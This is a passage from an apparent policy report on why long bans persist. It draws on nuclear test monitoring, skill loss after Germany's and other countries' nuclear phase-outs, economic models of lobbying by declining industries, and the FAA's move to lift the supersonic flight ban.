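The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force. It cannot take effect without ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications were missing in November 2025, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*. The organisation that administers it, the CTBTO, therefore exists only in preparatory form. VCDNP's *Governing the Atom Brief 7* (2024) explains that governments set it up early because they wanted the verification system to be fully working when the treaty took effect.

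That system is now nearly complete, with 301 of 321 planned stations installed by June 2025, according to CTBTO (2025). It monitors the ground, sea and air for explosions, and samples the air for radioactive particles and gases. New Era's *Floyd reappointed as CTBTO executive secretary* reported that when member states reappointed the organisation's head, Robert Floyd, for a second term, he promised to work for the treaty's entry into force and to protect the organisation and its network. The organisation also runs training courses and a youth group to promote the treaty.

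This is the most open advocacy by any of the five bodies, and it has not brought the treaty into force. Indonesia was the most recent of the 44 states to ratify, in 2012. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, which raised the number of missing ratifications from eight to nine. The United States stopped testing in 1992, before the treaty or the organisation existed, so the staff can't have caused that.

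The monitoring network is more persuasive than the promotional work. It detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, and a government that hopes to test in secret has to take it into account. The largest powers can detect tests themselves, but most countries can't, and the network gives them evidence that doesn't come from a rival. The network is the part of the model that would be most useful to a future AI inspectorate.

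The network's existence also protects its funding. In November 2025 members approved the 2026–27 budget by consensus, although they disagreed widely about its size. *Philippines Lauded for Its Leadership*, an account of the meeting, describes calls for savings that would spare station maintenance and training. Governments had spent almost three decades building the stations, and even those that wanted a smaller budget did not want to lose them.

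### Staff accused of favouring an industry

The International Seabed Authority, which the UN law of the sea convention created to organise mining in international waters, shows that staff can also favour the industry they oversee. Commercial mining has not begun there, and more than 30 governments want a moratorium or a pause. In 2022 *The New York Times* reported that the authority's staff had given a mining company data on valuable seabed areas that the authority had set aside for developing countries. A German official accused the authority's secretary-general, Michael Lodge, of taking sides against a delay. Lodge rejected the accusations.

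The authority collects fees from companies that explore the seabed and would collect royalties if they mined it, so in this case it has a budget motive to favour mining. But its members can change its leadership, and in 2024 they voted 79 to 34 to replace Lodge with Leticia Carvalho, a Brazilian oceanographer who had promised more transparency.

### What would change without the staff

Member states do more than administrators to keep the bans on whaling, ivory and cannabis, and voting rules matter most when opinion is closely divided. The whaling moratorium has far more votes than it needs, and most CITES members oppose even a limited sale of ivory, so both bans would survive if all the administrative staff resigned. On cannabis, governments chose to delay the vote and decided its result, and the simple majority rule made the change possible.

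The ozone treaty would suffer more without the bodies that administer it. Its limits would remain law, but many developing countries would lose the money and advice that help them comply. Donor governments still decide how much money there is, as they showed in Kigali. Without the CTBTO, the nuclear powers could keep refraining from tests, but most other governments would find it harder to know whether any had tested.

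## How skills and supply chains are lost: nuclear power

Nuclear power is a better test than whaling of whether a long ban destroys skills, because Norwegian fishermen and Japanese research crews stayed in practice during the whaling moratorium. Building a reactor takes thousands of specialised workers, and suppliers have to meet exacting standards. Several countries banned new reactors, or stopped ordering them, for decades before trying to build them again. Their experience gives some idea of the restart cost, meaning what an industry must spend on plant, people and markets to resume after a ban.

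### Learning by doing

Workers get faster at a task as they repeat it, and engineers find and fix faults in the process. Economists call this learning by doing. T. P. Wright, who studied aircraft factories in the 1930s, found that the labour and materials in each plane fell by a fixed share every time cumulative output doubled. The usual formula is:

L = A × E^b

Here L is the labour needed to build one plane, A is the labour the first plane took, and E is experience, measured by the number of planes the factory has built. The exponent b is negative and sets the speed of learning, because each doubling of E multiplies labour by 2^b. Wright's result became known as the 20 per cent curve, for which b is about −0.32. If the first plane takes 100,000 hours, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth 51,200.

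In this formula, experience can only grow. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* showed that the formula fails for the L-1011 TriStar, an airliner that Lockheed built 250 of between 1970 and 1984. The direct labour needed per plane fell to 226,000 hours by the 112th, about a sixth of what the first took, then rose again even though cumulative output was still growing. A strike in late 1977 does not explain the rise, because hours per plane peaked more than two years after it ended. Nor was Lockheed keeping idle workers on the payroll. If it had been, hours per plane would have peaked when output was lowest, but they peaked as output recovered.

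Benkard's main explanation is organisational forgetting, the loss of productive skill when an organisation stops or slows production. Aircraft makers lay people off when orders fall and often can't get the same people back. At Lockheed, union seniority rules also moved many of the remaining workers into jobs they had to learn from scratch. Benkard therefore let experience decay every month:

E this month = 0.96 × E last month + planes finished last month

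If production stops for a year, 0.96^12 or 61 per cent of the experience is left. Benkard's estimate of b is −0.63, so each plane then takes 0.61^−0.63, or about 1.36 times, as much labour as before. A plane that took 250,000 hours before the stop would take about 340,000 after it. The same arithmetic gives these figures for longer stops:

| Length of stop | Experience left | Labour per plane, compared with before |
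|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 61% | 1.4 times |
| 2 years | 38% | 1.9 times |
| 5 years | 9% | 4.7 times |
| 10 years | 0.7% | 22 times |

The last row can't be right. Lockheed's best planes took a sixth of the labour of the first, so a factor of 22 would mean that a factory with drawings, tools and a proven design needed far more labour than one that started with none of them. The decay must slow at some point, but we can't tell when from Benkard's data, because they cover a factory that never closed.

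The formula also implies that an industry can lose skill without stopping production. At a steady rate, experience levels off at 25 months' worth of output, because the 4 per cent lost each month then equals the month's output. A factory that makes two planes a month never has more than 50 planes' worth of experience, however many it has built. If it drops to one a month, its experience eventually halves and labour per plane rises by about 55 per cent. A country that orders one reactor every ten years is in a similar position, with or without a ban.

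Benkard doubted that forgetting matters in every industry. When he wrote, researchers had documented it only in aircraft, ships and service franchises, which all depend on individual workers' skill and have high staff turnover. Reactor construction also depends on workers' skill, but its learning curve is much less regular than that of aircraft. Arnulf Grubler found in 2010 that French reactors became more expensive to build as the programme went on, partly because the designs kept growing and changing. Later work with better cost data found a smaller increase, and some learning when builders repeated the same design. Benkard similarly found that only about 70 per cent of Lockheed's experience carried over to a new version of the same plane, so the first plane of the new version took about 25 per cent more labour. Someone who builds a new design after a long gap loses experience both to forgetting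 and to the change in design.

### Tacit knowledge and the "uninvention" of the bomb

A learning curve measures the effect of experience but does not show what experienced people know. Some of their knowledge is explicit, meaning they can put it into words or symbols and store it in documents. The rest is tacit. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* cites the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who define tacit knowledge as knowledge that has not been written down and perhaps cannot be. People learn it by working beside someone who has it.

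MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used the idea of tacit knowledge to question the common claim that nobody can uninvent the bomb. If design work stopped and the last designers had no successors to teach, they argued, the weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" be uninvented. A government that wanted them again would still have the documents, but its scientists would have to rediscover much of the practical skill.

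MacKenzie and Spinardi's main evidence is the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The first plans, in 1942, allowed for 18 physicists and 20 assistants, because the physics seemed nearly complete and the rest looked like routine engineering. Less than three years later, the technical staff had reached about 3,000, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which contains a version of the same argument. Even talented physicists struggled with implosion until Geoffrey Taylor, a British specialist in fluid dynamics, supplied the intuition they lacked. Four decades later, American designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that their computer models still left out major pieces of physics. The designers considered a test result within 25 per cent of the prediction pretty good.

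Los Alamos had a harder task than a new bomb project would, because it was the first laboratory to try. Its staff had to find out which methods failed, while anyone starting now knows that a bomb is possible and has better computers and far more published physics. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes an American experiment in which three young physicists, working part-time for three years, produced a design in 1967. A weapons designer told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". But they never had to build it, and Los Alamos needed most of its people for production. In a summary of their case for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi put technological skill on a par with knowledge of nuclear physics.

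The American laboratories have also trained new weapons scientists since nuclear testing stopped, as the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* recounts. This shows that people can keep a skill without its most important form of practice if someone funds the laboratories, but not what would happen if the laboratories closed. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of a wider process in which a state also gives up the materials and institutions of a weapons programme. That seems sensible, because loss of practice makes restarting a programme slower and more expensive but is unlikely to prevent it on its own.

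### Germany after the last shutdown

In 2002 Germany's parliament barred permits for new commercial reactors and limited how much electricity the existing ones could produce. It extended the reactors' operating lives in 2010, then reversed itself after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, closing eight of the seventeen at once and setting closing dates for the rest. The last three shut on 15 April 2023, more than sixty years after a German reactor first supplied the grid, according to *The shutdown of the last NPPs in Germany*, a review by the reactor safety institute GRS.

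Reactor operators train on full copies of a control room. For almost forty years, licensed staff from German and Dutch plants trained at one centre in Essen (Enlit, *KSG*). By October 2025, KTG's *Not just for emergencies*, an announcement of a lecture by one of the centre's trainers, called it the former simulator centre. *Der Atomausstieg als strategischer Fehler* (Peters and Klute, 2026), which advocates Germany's return to nuclear power, says the country would have to build a new national centre and send trainees abroad until it opened.

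Universities cut back much earlier. In atw's *Interview mit Dr. Thomas Walter Tromm* (2024), the head of the nuclear safety programme at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology says that universities had been closing professorships for twenty years and that the research centres' basic funding had shrunk over the same period. He partly blames the difficulty of attracting students to a subject that much of the public distrusts. The nuclear institute at Stuttgart still offers courses on reactor physics and safety, including designs that nobody in Germany may build (atw, 2023). But short grants pay for much of the remaining research. According to GDCh (2026), a position paper by the German Chemical Society, grants in nuclear chemistry run for three or four years and mostly fund doctoral students, who rarely find a permanent university post afterwards.

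The environment ministry (BMUKN)'s *Strategy for Competence Building and the Development of Future Talent* sets out how Germany should preserve its knowledge of nuclear safety after the phase-out. The country still needs people to supervise research reactors and waste stores and to judge the safety of foreign plants near its borders. The plan has not satisfied the government's own advisers. In February 2026 its commissions on radiation protection (SSK), reactor safety (RSK) and waste (ESK) warned in their first joint appeal, *Competences for preparedness, safety and progress*, that Germany has for years been on a path towards losing these skills.

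Suppliers adapted better than universities. *Entwicklungen und Bedarfe der Reaktorsicherheit* (2025), by Kompetenzverbund Kerntechnik, an alliance of research centres, universities and companies, reports that the reactor builder Framatome and the TÜV inspection companies now do more of their nuclear work abroad, and that this supports jobs in Germany. Plants that enrich uranium or make reactor fuel also stayed open because the phase-out covered only power stations. *Expertise in nuclear technology*, by the industry's trade association, KernD, claims that a large part of German expertise is still available.

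These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the research alliance is talking mostly about independent safety research and KernD about what companies can sell. The two groups' interests also explain some of the difference in tone. The alliance wants more public money, so it has a reason to describe the loss as severe, while KernD's members are looking for foreign customers and have a reason to play it down. Neither gives a count of the engineers who left. Nuklearforum Schweiz's *Lehre, Forschung und Nachwuchs in der Schweizer Kernenergie* (2019), an industry dossier from Switzerland, where plants recruit German staff, offers some outside support for the gloomier view. It called Germany a reservoir of highly qualified workers and predicted that this supply would shrink quickly after the last shutdown.

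Dismantling reactors keeps some nuclear workers employed. It will take decades and cost tens of billions of euros, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Nuclear plant operator's insolvency could shift dismantling costs to German taxpayers*. But the work gives them no practice at running a reactor, and once it is finished the reactor is gone.

The ban caused only part of this decline. West German utilities began building their last large reactors in 1982 and connected the last of them to the grid in 1989, thirteen years before parliament prohibited new ones. Demand for electricity had grown more slowly than the utilities expected, and public opposition had made new sites hard to find. By 2002 most of the people who had managed the construction of a German reactor must have been near retirement or working on something else. The decline in the operating workforce, however, was due to the law, which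 closed working plants that could have run for years longer. The phase-out, not gas prices, left the simulator centre without German customers.

### The first reactors after a long gap

Other Western countries lost the ability to build reactors quickly even though they had no lasting ban. American utilities stopped starting new reactors in the late 1970s, as demand slowed, interest rates rose and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island brought stricter and slower regulation. France had built so many reactors by the 1990s that it had surplus power. Finland's parliament rejected a fifth reactor in 1993, then approved one in 2002. All three countries kept their existing reactors running, so they still had operators and regulators, but few people who had recently built a reactor.

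| Reactor | Previous construction start in the country | Construction began | Planned opening | Began supplying power regularly or connected to the grid | Cost, first estimate and later figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | 1975 | 2005 | 2009 | 2023 | About €3 billion; about €11 billion |
| Flamanville 3, France | 1991 | 2007 | 2012 | 2024 | €3.3 billion; €13.2 billion before financing |
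| Vogtle 3 and 4, United States | Late 1970s | 2013 | 2016–17 | 2023–24 | About $14 billion; more than $30 billion |

Lost skill was one reason for these overruns. Jean-Martin Folz, a former car industry executive who reviewed Flamanville for the French government in 2019, listed a general loss of skills among the causes, along with unrealistic early estimates and weak project management. Inspectors had found faulty welds in the main steam pipes, and the repairs took years. At Vogtle, many of the large prefabricated sections arrived from the factory late or with defects. Westinghouse, which designed the reactors, went bankrupt during construction.

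But the length of the gap does not predict the length of the delay. France had the shortest gap of the three and took seventeen years to finish its reactor, while the United States took ten after about 35 years without starting one. All three projects also used new designs, and builders began work before the drawings were complete. American regulators added to the redesign work by requiring new reactors to withstand the impact of a large aircraft.

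China, which had been building reactors continuously, used the same two designs at about the same time. Its first reactor of the Vogtle type, at Sanmen, took about nine years, only a year less than Vogtle 3. So most of the American delay may have come from the immature design, which held up an experienced industry almost as much. At Taishan, China built the Flamanville and Olkiluoto design in about nine years, roughly half the time the European reactors took. Some of that difference must have causes other than practice, including cheaper labour and the chance to learn from mistakes at Olkiluoto, which started four years earlier. Lost skill could therefore explain at most eight or nine years of the delay at the European sites and about one year at Vogtle.

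Cheap gas affected how many reactors utilities ordered more than how long each one took to build. In the late 2000s American companies applied for licences for about two dozen reactors. Then hydraulic fracturing lowered gas prices, and only two projects, Vogtle and V.C. Summer in South Carolina, went ahead with full construction. V.C. Summer's owners abandoned it in 2017. Vogtle's workers learned from building the first unit, and the US Department of Energy estimated that the second cost about 30 per cent less. When they finished it in 2024, no American utility had another large reactor of that type under construction. Benkard's reasoning implies that the workers began losing their experience straight away, even though no ban was in force.

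### Countries that changed their minds

| Country | Restriction | Reversal | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Phase-out decision in 1980 | Replacements legal from 2011; limits on number and location removed in 2024 | Six reactors running, no new one under construction |
| Italy | Referendum in 1987; last reactors closed by 1990 | Law of 2009, which voters overturned in 2011; new bill in 2025 | No reactors running or under construction |
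| Belgium | Phase-out law of 2003 | Repeal in May 2025 | Two of seven reactors running, no new one under construction |
| South Korea | Phase-out policy from 2017 | New government's policy from 2022 | Large fleet running, new reactors under construction |

Sweden has had the longest time to build since reversing its ban on new reactors. After a referendum in 1980, parliament decided to close all reactors by 2010, a date it later dropped. From 1987 to 2006, Swedish law also banned drawing up plans, calculating costs or ordering equipment for a new reactor. Critics called this the thought ban, and it came close to prohibiting reactor design work as well as construction. Parliament allowed replacement reactors from 2011, but by 2026 nobody had started building one.

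The old ban explains little of that delay. Between 2015 and 2020, owners closed four Swedish reactors, although no law required it, because cheap electricity and a special tax on reactors made them unprofitable. Owners who were closing working reactors had no reason to order new ones. Interest returned when electricity prices rose and the state offered help. In 2025 parliament approved state loans and price guarantees, and that August the state-owned utility Vattenfall narrowed its choice of supplier to two makers of small reactors, one American and one British. Sweden has not completed a reactor of its own since 1985, so it will rely on a foreign design whichever supplier Vattenfall picks. It still has trained operators and an experienced regulator because six reactors have stayed in operation.

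Italy has no operating reactors and no recent generation of operators. The 1987 referendum, held after the Chernobyl accident, removed several legal supports for nuclear power without forbidding it, and governments then closed the remaining plants. Silvio Berlusconi's government passed a law for new reactors in 2009. The energy company Enel planned to build several with its French counterpart EDF, but in June 2011, three months after Fukushima, about 94 per cent of voters rejected the plan. Some Italian expertise survived abroad, since Enel has owned reactors in Slovakia and Spain and the engineering company Ansaldo Nucleare has worked on Romania's plant. But almost forty years after the first referendum, Italy is still working on its legal framework. In 2025 Giorgia Meloni's government drafted a bill that would authorise it to write new nuclear rules.

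Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out before completing it, so it is the best case for seeing what a law can and can't restore. The government had already agreed with the owner, Engie, to run the two newest reactors until 2035, and they are still working. The repeal in May 2025 removed the legal obstacle to keeping others open, yet Tihange 1 closed that autumn and Doel 2 at the end of November. Engie had spent years planning its staffing, fuel and safety work around their closure, and it did not want to invest in them again. Kompetenzverbund Kerntechnik lists Belgium among the countries planning or considering new reactors, but no company has begun to build one there.

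South Korea's phase-out was short and incomplete. President Moon Jae-in announced it in 2017, but a citizens' panel voted to finish two reactors already under construction, and Korean companies went on building four more at Barakah in the United Arab Emirates. Suppliers lost domestic orders and complained, though their engineers still had reactors to work on. President Yoon Suk Yeol reversed the policy in 2022. Two suspended reactors, Shin Hanul 3 and 4, received construction permits in September 2024 and should open in 2032 and 2033 instead of 2022 and 2023. The pause of about five years delayed them by about ten, mostly because of paperwork and planning, including a repeated environmental assessment. Korea could resume with its own design and its own suppliers, which neither Sweden nor Italy can do.

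### How long a rebuild takes

German politicians disagree about whether the country could still reverse its nuclear phase-out. In March 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz said he regretted the phase-out but called it "irreversible". His economy minister, Katherina Reiche, wants small modular reactors, a newer type that manufacturers plan to build largely in factories, but rules out returning to the old plants. Peters and Klute think "irreversible" is a great exaggeration. They are right legally, because parliament could delete the permit ban in section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act in a single vote.

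The rest of their list takes longer. They allow two or three years just to revise the technical rules, and they want new professorships as well as the simulator centre. A university that has closed its chair in reactor technology must first find a professor, perhaps from abroad. Students who enrol after that need about five years for a master's degree, then several more working under experienced supervisors before they can take charge of a shift or a construction site. If those supervisors have retired by then, the trainees can't learn the tacit part of the job in their own country.

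The International Atomic Energy Agency sets out 19 areas of preparation for countries starting from nothing, from regulation to waste, and expects them to take 10 to 15 years. Peters and Klute argue that Germany could skip some of this because it has done it before. If it needed the full period, a German government that repealed the ban in 2026 would have a reactor between 2036 and 2041. Poland, which has never had a nuclear power station, expects its first in 2035 or 2036 after about ten years of planning. Much less than a decade seems unlikely for Germany, since these comparisons come from advocates of a return, who have good reason to give a short estimate.

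A plant can return to service far more quickly if its owners keep it in working order. Japan's utilities shut all their reactors after Fukushima but did not dismantle most of them. After meeting new safety rules and winning local consent, they had restarted 14 by the end of 2024, one of them after almost thirteen years. They had kept paying their staff through years without income from the reactors. German owners, who had no legal prospect of a restart, began dismantling theirs.

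A country can also buy the skill it lacks. The United Arab Emirates had no nuclear industry when it decided on nuclear power in 2008, but its first reactor was running in 2020. The Korean utility KEPCO brought a design it had built at home and took responsibility for the whole project, while the Emirates trained its own operators and regulators. Sweden and Poland are also relying on foreign suppliers. This works because the bans and pauses in nuclear power were national, so other countries were always still building reactors. After a worldwide ban of the same length, there would be no such supplier to hire.

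## Whether a shrinking industry lobbies less

A high restart cost weakens an industry politically as well as technically, because owners who would have to rebuild everything gain less from the end of a ban. If long bans outlast their opponents, this may be one reason. But this reasoning depends on an industry losing the wish or the means to fight once it has no ships, plant or trained people. Most research on that question looks at industries that lose sales to imports, and it supports two opposite answers.

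### Why it might lobby less

Hathaway (1998), in *Positive Feedback*, found that when a government lowers trade barriers, industries facing high and rising import competition often become less protectionist in the long term, even though they lose sales. Her explanation is that competition forces companies to adjust. A company has less use for a tariff once it has learned to sell at the world price, and none if it has closed.

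Hathaway wanted to explain why the same producers demand more protection at some times than at others, so she followed producers over time, with the American textile industry between 1960 and 1992 as a main case. Following one industry avoids comparing weavers with steelmakers, but much besides trade policy changed over those three decades.

Brookings' *Textiles and Terrorism*, a commentary from the early 2000s, describes American textile workers and companies struggling to keep tariffs that were three times the national average, although employment in textiles and clothing had halved in thirty years. This suggests that an industry can lose half its workers and still lobby hard. It is compatible with Hathaway's finding if their demands had fallen from an even higher level. The commentary adds that the textile companies became more determined because the American footwear industry had largely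 disappeared.

Hathaway's argument is about what companies want, while *Protection as a Commitment Problem* (Davis 2019) examines their power to get it. In the paper's mathematical model, opening trade reduces an industry's political influence over time. The industry has fewer members and less profit to spend on politics, and the surviving companies tend to be exporters, which object less to open trade. The industries that gained from trade also have more money to oppose the shrinking industry.

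Davis uses this decline to explain why industries fight so hard at the start. Compensating the losers would cost the country less than protecting them. But once the workers have moved to other jobs they are hard to organise, and a later government could easily stop paying. An industry that foresees this will hold out for protection. By the same reasoning, owners threatened with a ban should distrust promises of compensation and spend heavily to prevent the ban, then oppose it less once it has weakened them. When Belgium's parliament repealed the nuclear phase-out in 2025, the country's nuclear operator, Engie, no longer wanted to invest in the reactors it had planned to close.

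### What repeal is worth to an industry

A simple model shows how a restart cost reduces the incentive to lobby. It is illustrative, and nobody has fitted it to a real ban. The most a company would pay to make repeal more likely is:

Maximum payment = increase in the chance of repeal × (present value of profits after repeal − restart cost)

Present value is what future income is worth today. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, $1.10 next year is worth $1 now, and a steady profit that continues forever is worth ten times its yearly amount. Costello, Gerber and Gaines estimate the profit from whaling at $31 million a year, which would have a present value of $310 million. If restarting the industry cost $100 million, a hypothetical figure, repeal would be worth $210 million, and raising the chance of repeal by one percentage point would be worth about $2.1 million.

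| What the owners still have | Restart cost | Value of repeal | Most they would pay for one percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, ready to use | None | $310 million | $3.1 million |
| Some ships and crews | $100 million | $210 million | $2.1 million |
| Very little | $200 million | $110 million | $1.1 million |
| Nothing, and no customers | $310 million or more | None | Nothing |

The top row applies to an industry that is still operating and wants to prevent a ban, since it stands to lose the full $310 million. If a ban leads the owners to scrap $100 million of equipment, the most they would spend per percentage point falls by about a third, even if they want to go back to work as much as ever. The value of repeal can't fall below zero, because nobody has to restart.

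Lower demand can matter more than lost equipment. If profits were only $14 million a year, as the 2025 catch suggests, and the restart still cost $100 million, repeal would be worth $40 million, and raising its chance by one percentage point would be worth $400,000. A higher discount rate also reduces the value of lobbying. At 20 per cent, which might suit a business whose legal position could change again, a percentage point in the original example is worth $550,000 instead of $2.1 million.

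The formula also treats the industry as one company. If ten equal companies shared the profits and the restart cost, each would pay at most $210,000 for a percentage point, and each would hope that the others paid. Shrinkage can reduce this free-rider problem. Hvalur, the only company that hunts fin whales in Iceland, would get the whole benefit of its own lobbying for that hunt. So a smaller industry has less to spend but may agree more easily to spend it. Below some size, though, it cannot pay even one lobbyist, and it may stop lobbying abruptly rather than gradually.

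### Why losing industries often lobby harder

Governments seem to help declining industries more than growing ones. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud point out in *Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying* (2007) that the most protected sectors in the United States and Europe, including farming, textiles, steel and shipbuilding, had been in decline for decades. This is odd if influence depends on money, because growing industries usually have more of it.

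Their explanation is that newcomers take away what a growing industry gains from lobbying. Suppose that entering an industry costs $100 million in training, advertising and equipment that the owner can't recover by selling the business. In a growing industry, newcomers keep arriving until a company is worth about $100 million. If the existing companies lobby for a subsidy that raises each company's value to $120 million, more newcomers arrive until the value falls back to $100 million, and the existing companies lose the gain they paid for.

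In a declining industry the same company might be worth only $60 million. A subsidy that raises this to $80 million attracts no newcomers, because nobody will pay $100 million to start a company worth $80 million. The existing companies keep the whole $20 million gain, so they have a reason to lobby for the subsidy. This holds only if the cost of entry is sunk, meaning that owners can't get it back once they've spent it.

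Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud build this into a model in which demand for each industry's products moves randomly between high and low, and the government weighs political contributions against public welfare. If no new companies can enter, every industry lobbies. With free entry, one stable outcome is that only industries with low demand lobby. Another is that they all lobby, but the extra lobbying in good times only draws in more companies, which leaves each one poorer when demand falls. The economists therefore expect only industries with low demand to lobby. Their case is stronger if newcomers can avoid contributing to the lobbying for even a short time.

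The model also covers an industry facing a permanent fall in demand for its products. Some companies close every year while the rest lobby and receive help. The industry still shrinks, but more slowly than it would without help, so shrinkage alone is poor evidence that an industry has stopped lobbying.

Most of the evidence they cite concerns protection rather than lobbying. A study of Germany from 1880 to 1978 found less protection when incomes grew faster than their trend. Their own work in progress on American data is more relevant because it measures spending on lobbying. In some versions of the analysis, industries spent more after demand fell if their investments were hard to recover. The fall in demand had no statistically significant effect by itself. This pattern fits the theory but supports it only weakly, because it does not appear in every version. Davis adds that a distressed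 industry's victories may show how badly it wants protection rather than how much power it has.

### When each argument applies to a ban

Which argument applies to a ban depends largely on whether the owners still have their equipment and experienced staff. Just after a ban begins, they have both and could resume cheaply, while a newcomer would have to buy everything. They would keep most of the gain from repeal, and Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud's reasoning suggests that they will lobby hard for it. Once they have scrapped the equipment and lost the staff, restarting would cost them about as much as it would cost anyone else. If the ban then ended, newcomers could enter and compete until profits barely covered that cost. The $210 million in the example would mostly disappear, and the former owners would have little reason to pay for repeal.

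This changes if the law limits who may enter the industry. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud warn that combining protection with restrictions on entry encourages more lobbying, because existing companies keep what they win. If repeal of a whaling ban came with catch quotas for former whaling companies, even those without ships might campaign for repeal.

In Brainard and Verdier's model in *The Political Economy of Declining Industries*, owners hit by foreign competition can pay to adjust or pay to lobby. Protection lets them put off adjusting, and owners who have not adjusted lobby more in the next period, so protection today leads to more protection later. A strict ban should have the opposite effect, because it forces owners to adjust and each adjustment leaves them less to lobby for. An exemption that keeps the industry working would preserve both its equipment and its lobby.

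A complete ban also takes away more of a company's sales than import competition does. A textile company that loses a third of its sales to imports can still pay a lobbyist from the rest, and it can adjust by making better cloth. A company under a complete ban earns nothing from the banned product and can adjust only by doing something else, as the CFC producers did. A complete ban should therefore reduce an industry's lobbying more than imports do, provided the owners have no other reason to maintain their plant.

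Decades into a ban, nobody can say who would get the jobs that repeal would create, which also weakens the case for repeal. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud cite the economist Anne Krueger, who argued that people care more about known individuals than about faceless ones.

Even the people who would get those jobs may not support repeal. Fernandez and Rodrik, whose work Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud also describe, imagine an economy with 45 workers in one industry and 55 in another. A reform would help the smaller industry and draw 15 workers into it from the larger one, so 60 of the 100 would gain. But each of the 55 knows only that he has a 27 per cent chance of being one of the 15, so he may sensibly oppose the reform. A young person in a port that gave up whaling decades ago would be similarly unsure of getting a whaling job if the ban were repealed.

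### When a government or a newcomer takes over

A government may lobby for an industry that is too small to lobby for itself, as Japan's has for whaling. It can count jobs in a coastal town or national pride as benefits and pay from taxes, so the formula does not limit its spending. A small industry is also cheap to support, so the shrinkage that weakens a private lobby may make a government more willing to replace it.

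A new company can also revive opposition to an old ban, as happened with supersonic flight over the United States. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a pressure wave that people on the ground hear as a loud bang, or sonic boom. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026) links the ban to public opinion surveys about noise.

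The ban did not destroy an American industry, because Congress had already stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971. Concorde, the British and French airliner, carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, mainly across the Atlantic. For most of the ban, no American company had a supersonic airliner close to sale, so nobody had much to gain from repeal. Aerion, which designed a supersonic business jet, ran out of money in 2021.

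Boom Supersonic, founded in Colorado in 2014, is trying to build an airliner for 60 to 80 passengers. The Western Journal's *Government May Start Allowing Supersonic Flight Over Land* (2026) lists orders from United, American and Japan Airlines. Boom has earned nothing from carrying passengers. Its investors pay for the work because they expect profits later, so the company could campaign to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land without the earnings an established industry would use. Its founder, Blake Scholl, has publicly pressed the government to lift the ban.

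Boom also had evidence that the old objection might no longer hold. In 2024 the FAA gave it special permission to fly a test aircraft, the XB-1, faster than sound. In February 2025 the company completed what it called a boomless cruise, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026). The technique, Mach cutoff, works because sound travels faster in the warmer air near the ground, which bends the pressure wave upwards. At the right height and speed, the wave turns back before reaching the ground. This works only slightly above the speed of sound, so an airliner using it has to fly more slowly over land than over the sea.

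| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1973 | The FAA bans civil supersonic flight over land |
| 2018 | Congress tells the FAA to modernise its supersonic policies |
| February 2025 | Boom reports a supersonic flight without a boom on the ground |
| June 2025 | President Trump orders the FAA to repeal the ban by 3 December |
| March 2026 | The House of Representatives passes a bill to allow boomless flights |
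| 30 June 2026 | The FAA proposes to replace the ban with a noise limit |
| Mid-2027 | The FAA's target for the final rules |

The FAA missed the president's deadline by almost seven months, and then issued only a proposal. National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) explains that an operator would have to show that its aircraft's boom adds no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot to the air pressure at the surface. Concorde's boom added close to 2. The public had until 17 August to comment. The FAA also has to write noise rules for take-off and landing before any manufacturer can sell a supersonic airliner for regular service.

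It is hard to say how much of this Boom caused. Congress had asked for new policies more than six years before the XB-1's boomless flight, and the administration favoured deregulation anyway. The government had also kept the research going. Rowe (2026), in *Duffy proposes rule for manufacturers to make civil supersonic aircraft*, reports that NASA is testing an aircraft that makes only a quiet thump. The Senate companion to the House bill, still pending at the end of June, is better evidence of Boom's influence. National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) names its lead sponsors as John Hickenlooper of Colorado and Ted Budd of North Carolina. Boom has its headquarters in Colorado and built its airliner factory in North Carolina, which created a local interest in repeal before the company had a product to sell.

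The ban had no comparable defenders. National Law Review reports that environmental groups and noise campaigners were preparing to oppose the proposal, but the people who would hear the booms are scattered, and most have never heard one. No competing industry depended on the ban, and some large airlines had ordered the aircraft it would restrict. The FAA can also change the rule without a supermajority. The ban seems to have lasted half a century mainly because hardly anyone with money wanted it to end.

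Boom is asking for less than a return to the pre-1973 rules, since the proposed limit would still keep out an aircraft as loud as Concorde. It also started with advantages that a newcomer to another banned industry might lack. American companies had kept building supersonic military jets and ordinary airliners, so Boom could hire engineers who already knew much of the work. Investors could also imagine a large market. A new whaling company could probably find sailors, but it would struggle to persuade investors that enough people want to buy the meat.

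## Forgone revenue as a pressure to end a ban, and the sums at stake in AI

Investors backed Boom Supersonic because they expected profits from a market that a ban had closed. A government can have a similar motive, since it collects no tax on a product that nobody may sell. Both motives come from forgone revenue, the income that investors or the government would have earned without the ban. This can be much less than an industry's total income, because a ban may leave part of the business legal. It also changes with prices, demand and the state of public finances, so a ban that cost little when it passed can become expensive later. Whaling is a poor test of this pressure, because the forgone profit was small and has probably fallen. The American bans on alcohol and new offshore drilling came under much more pressure of this kind.

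### Alcohol Prohibition

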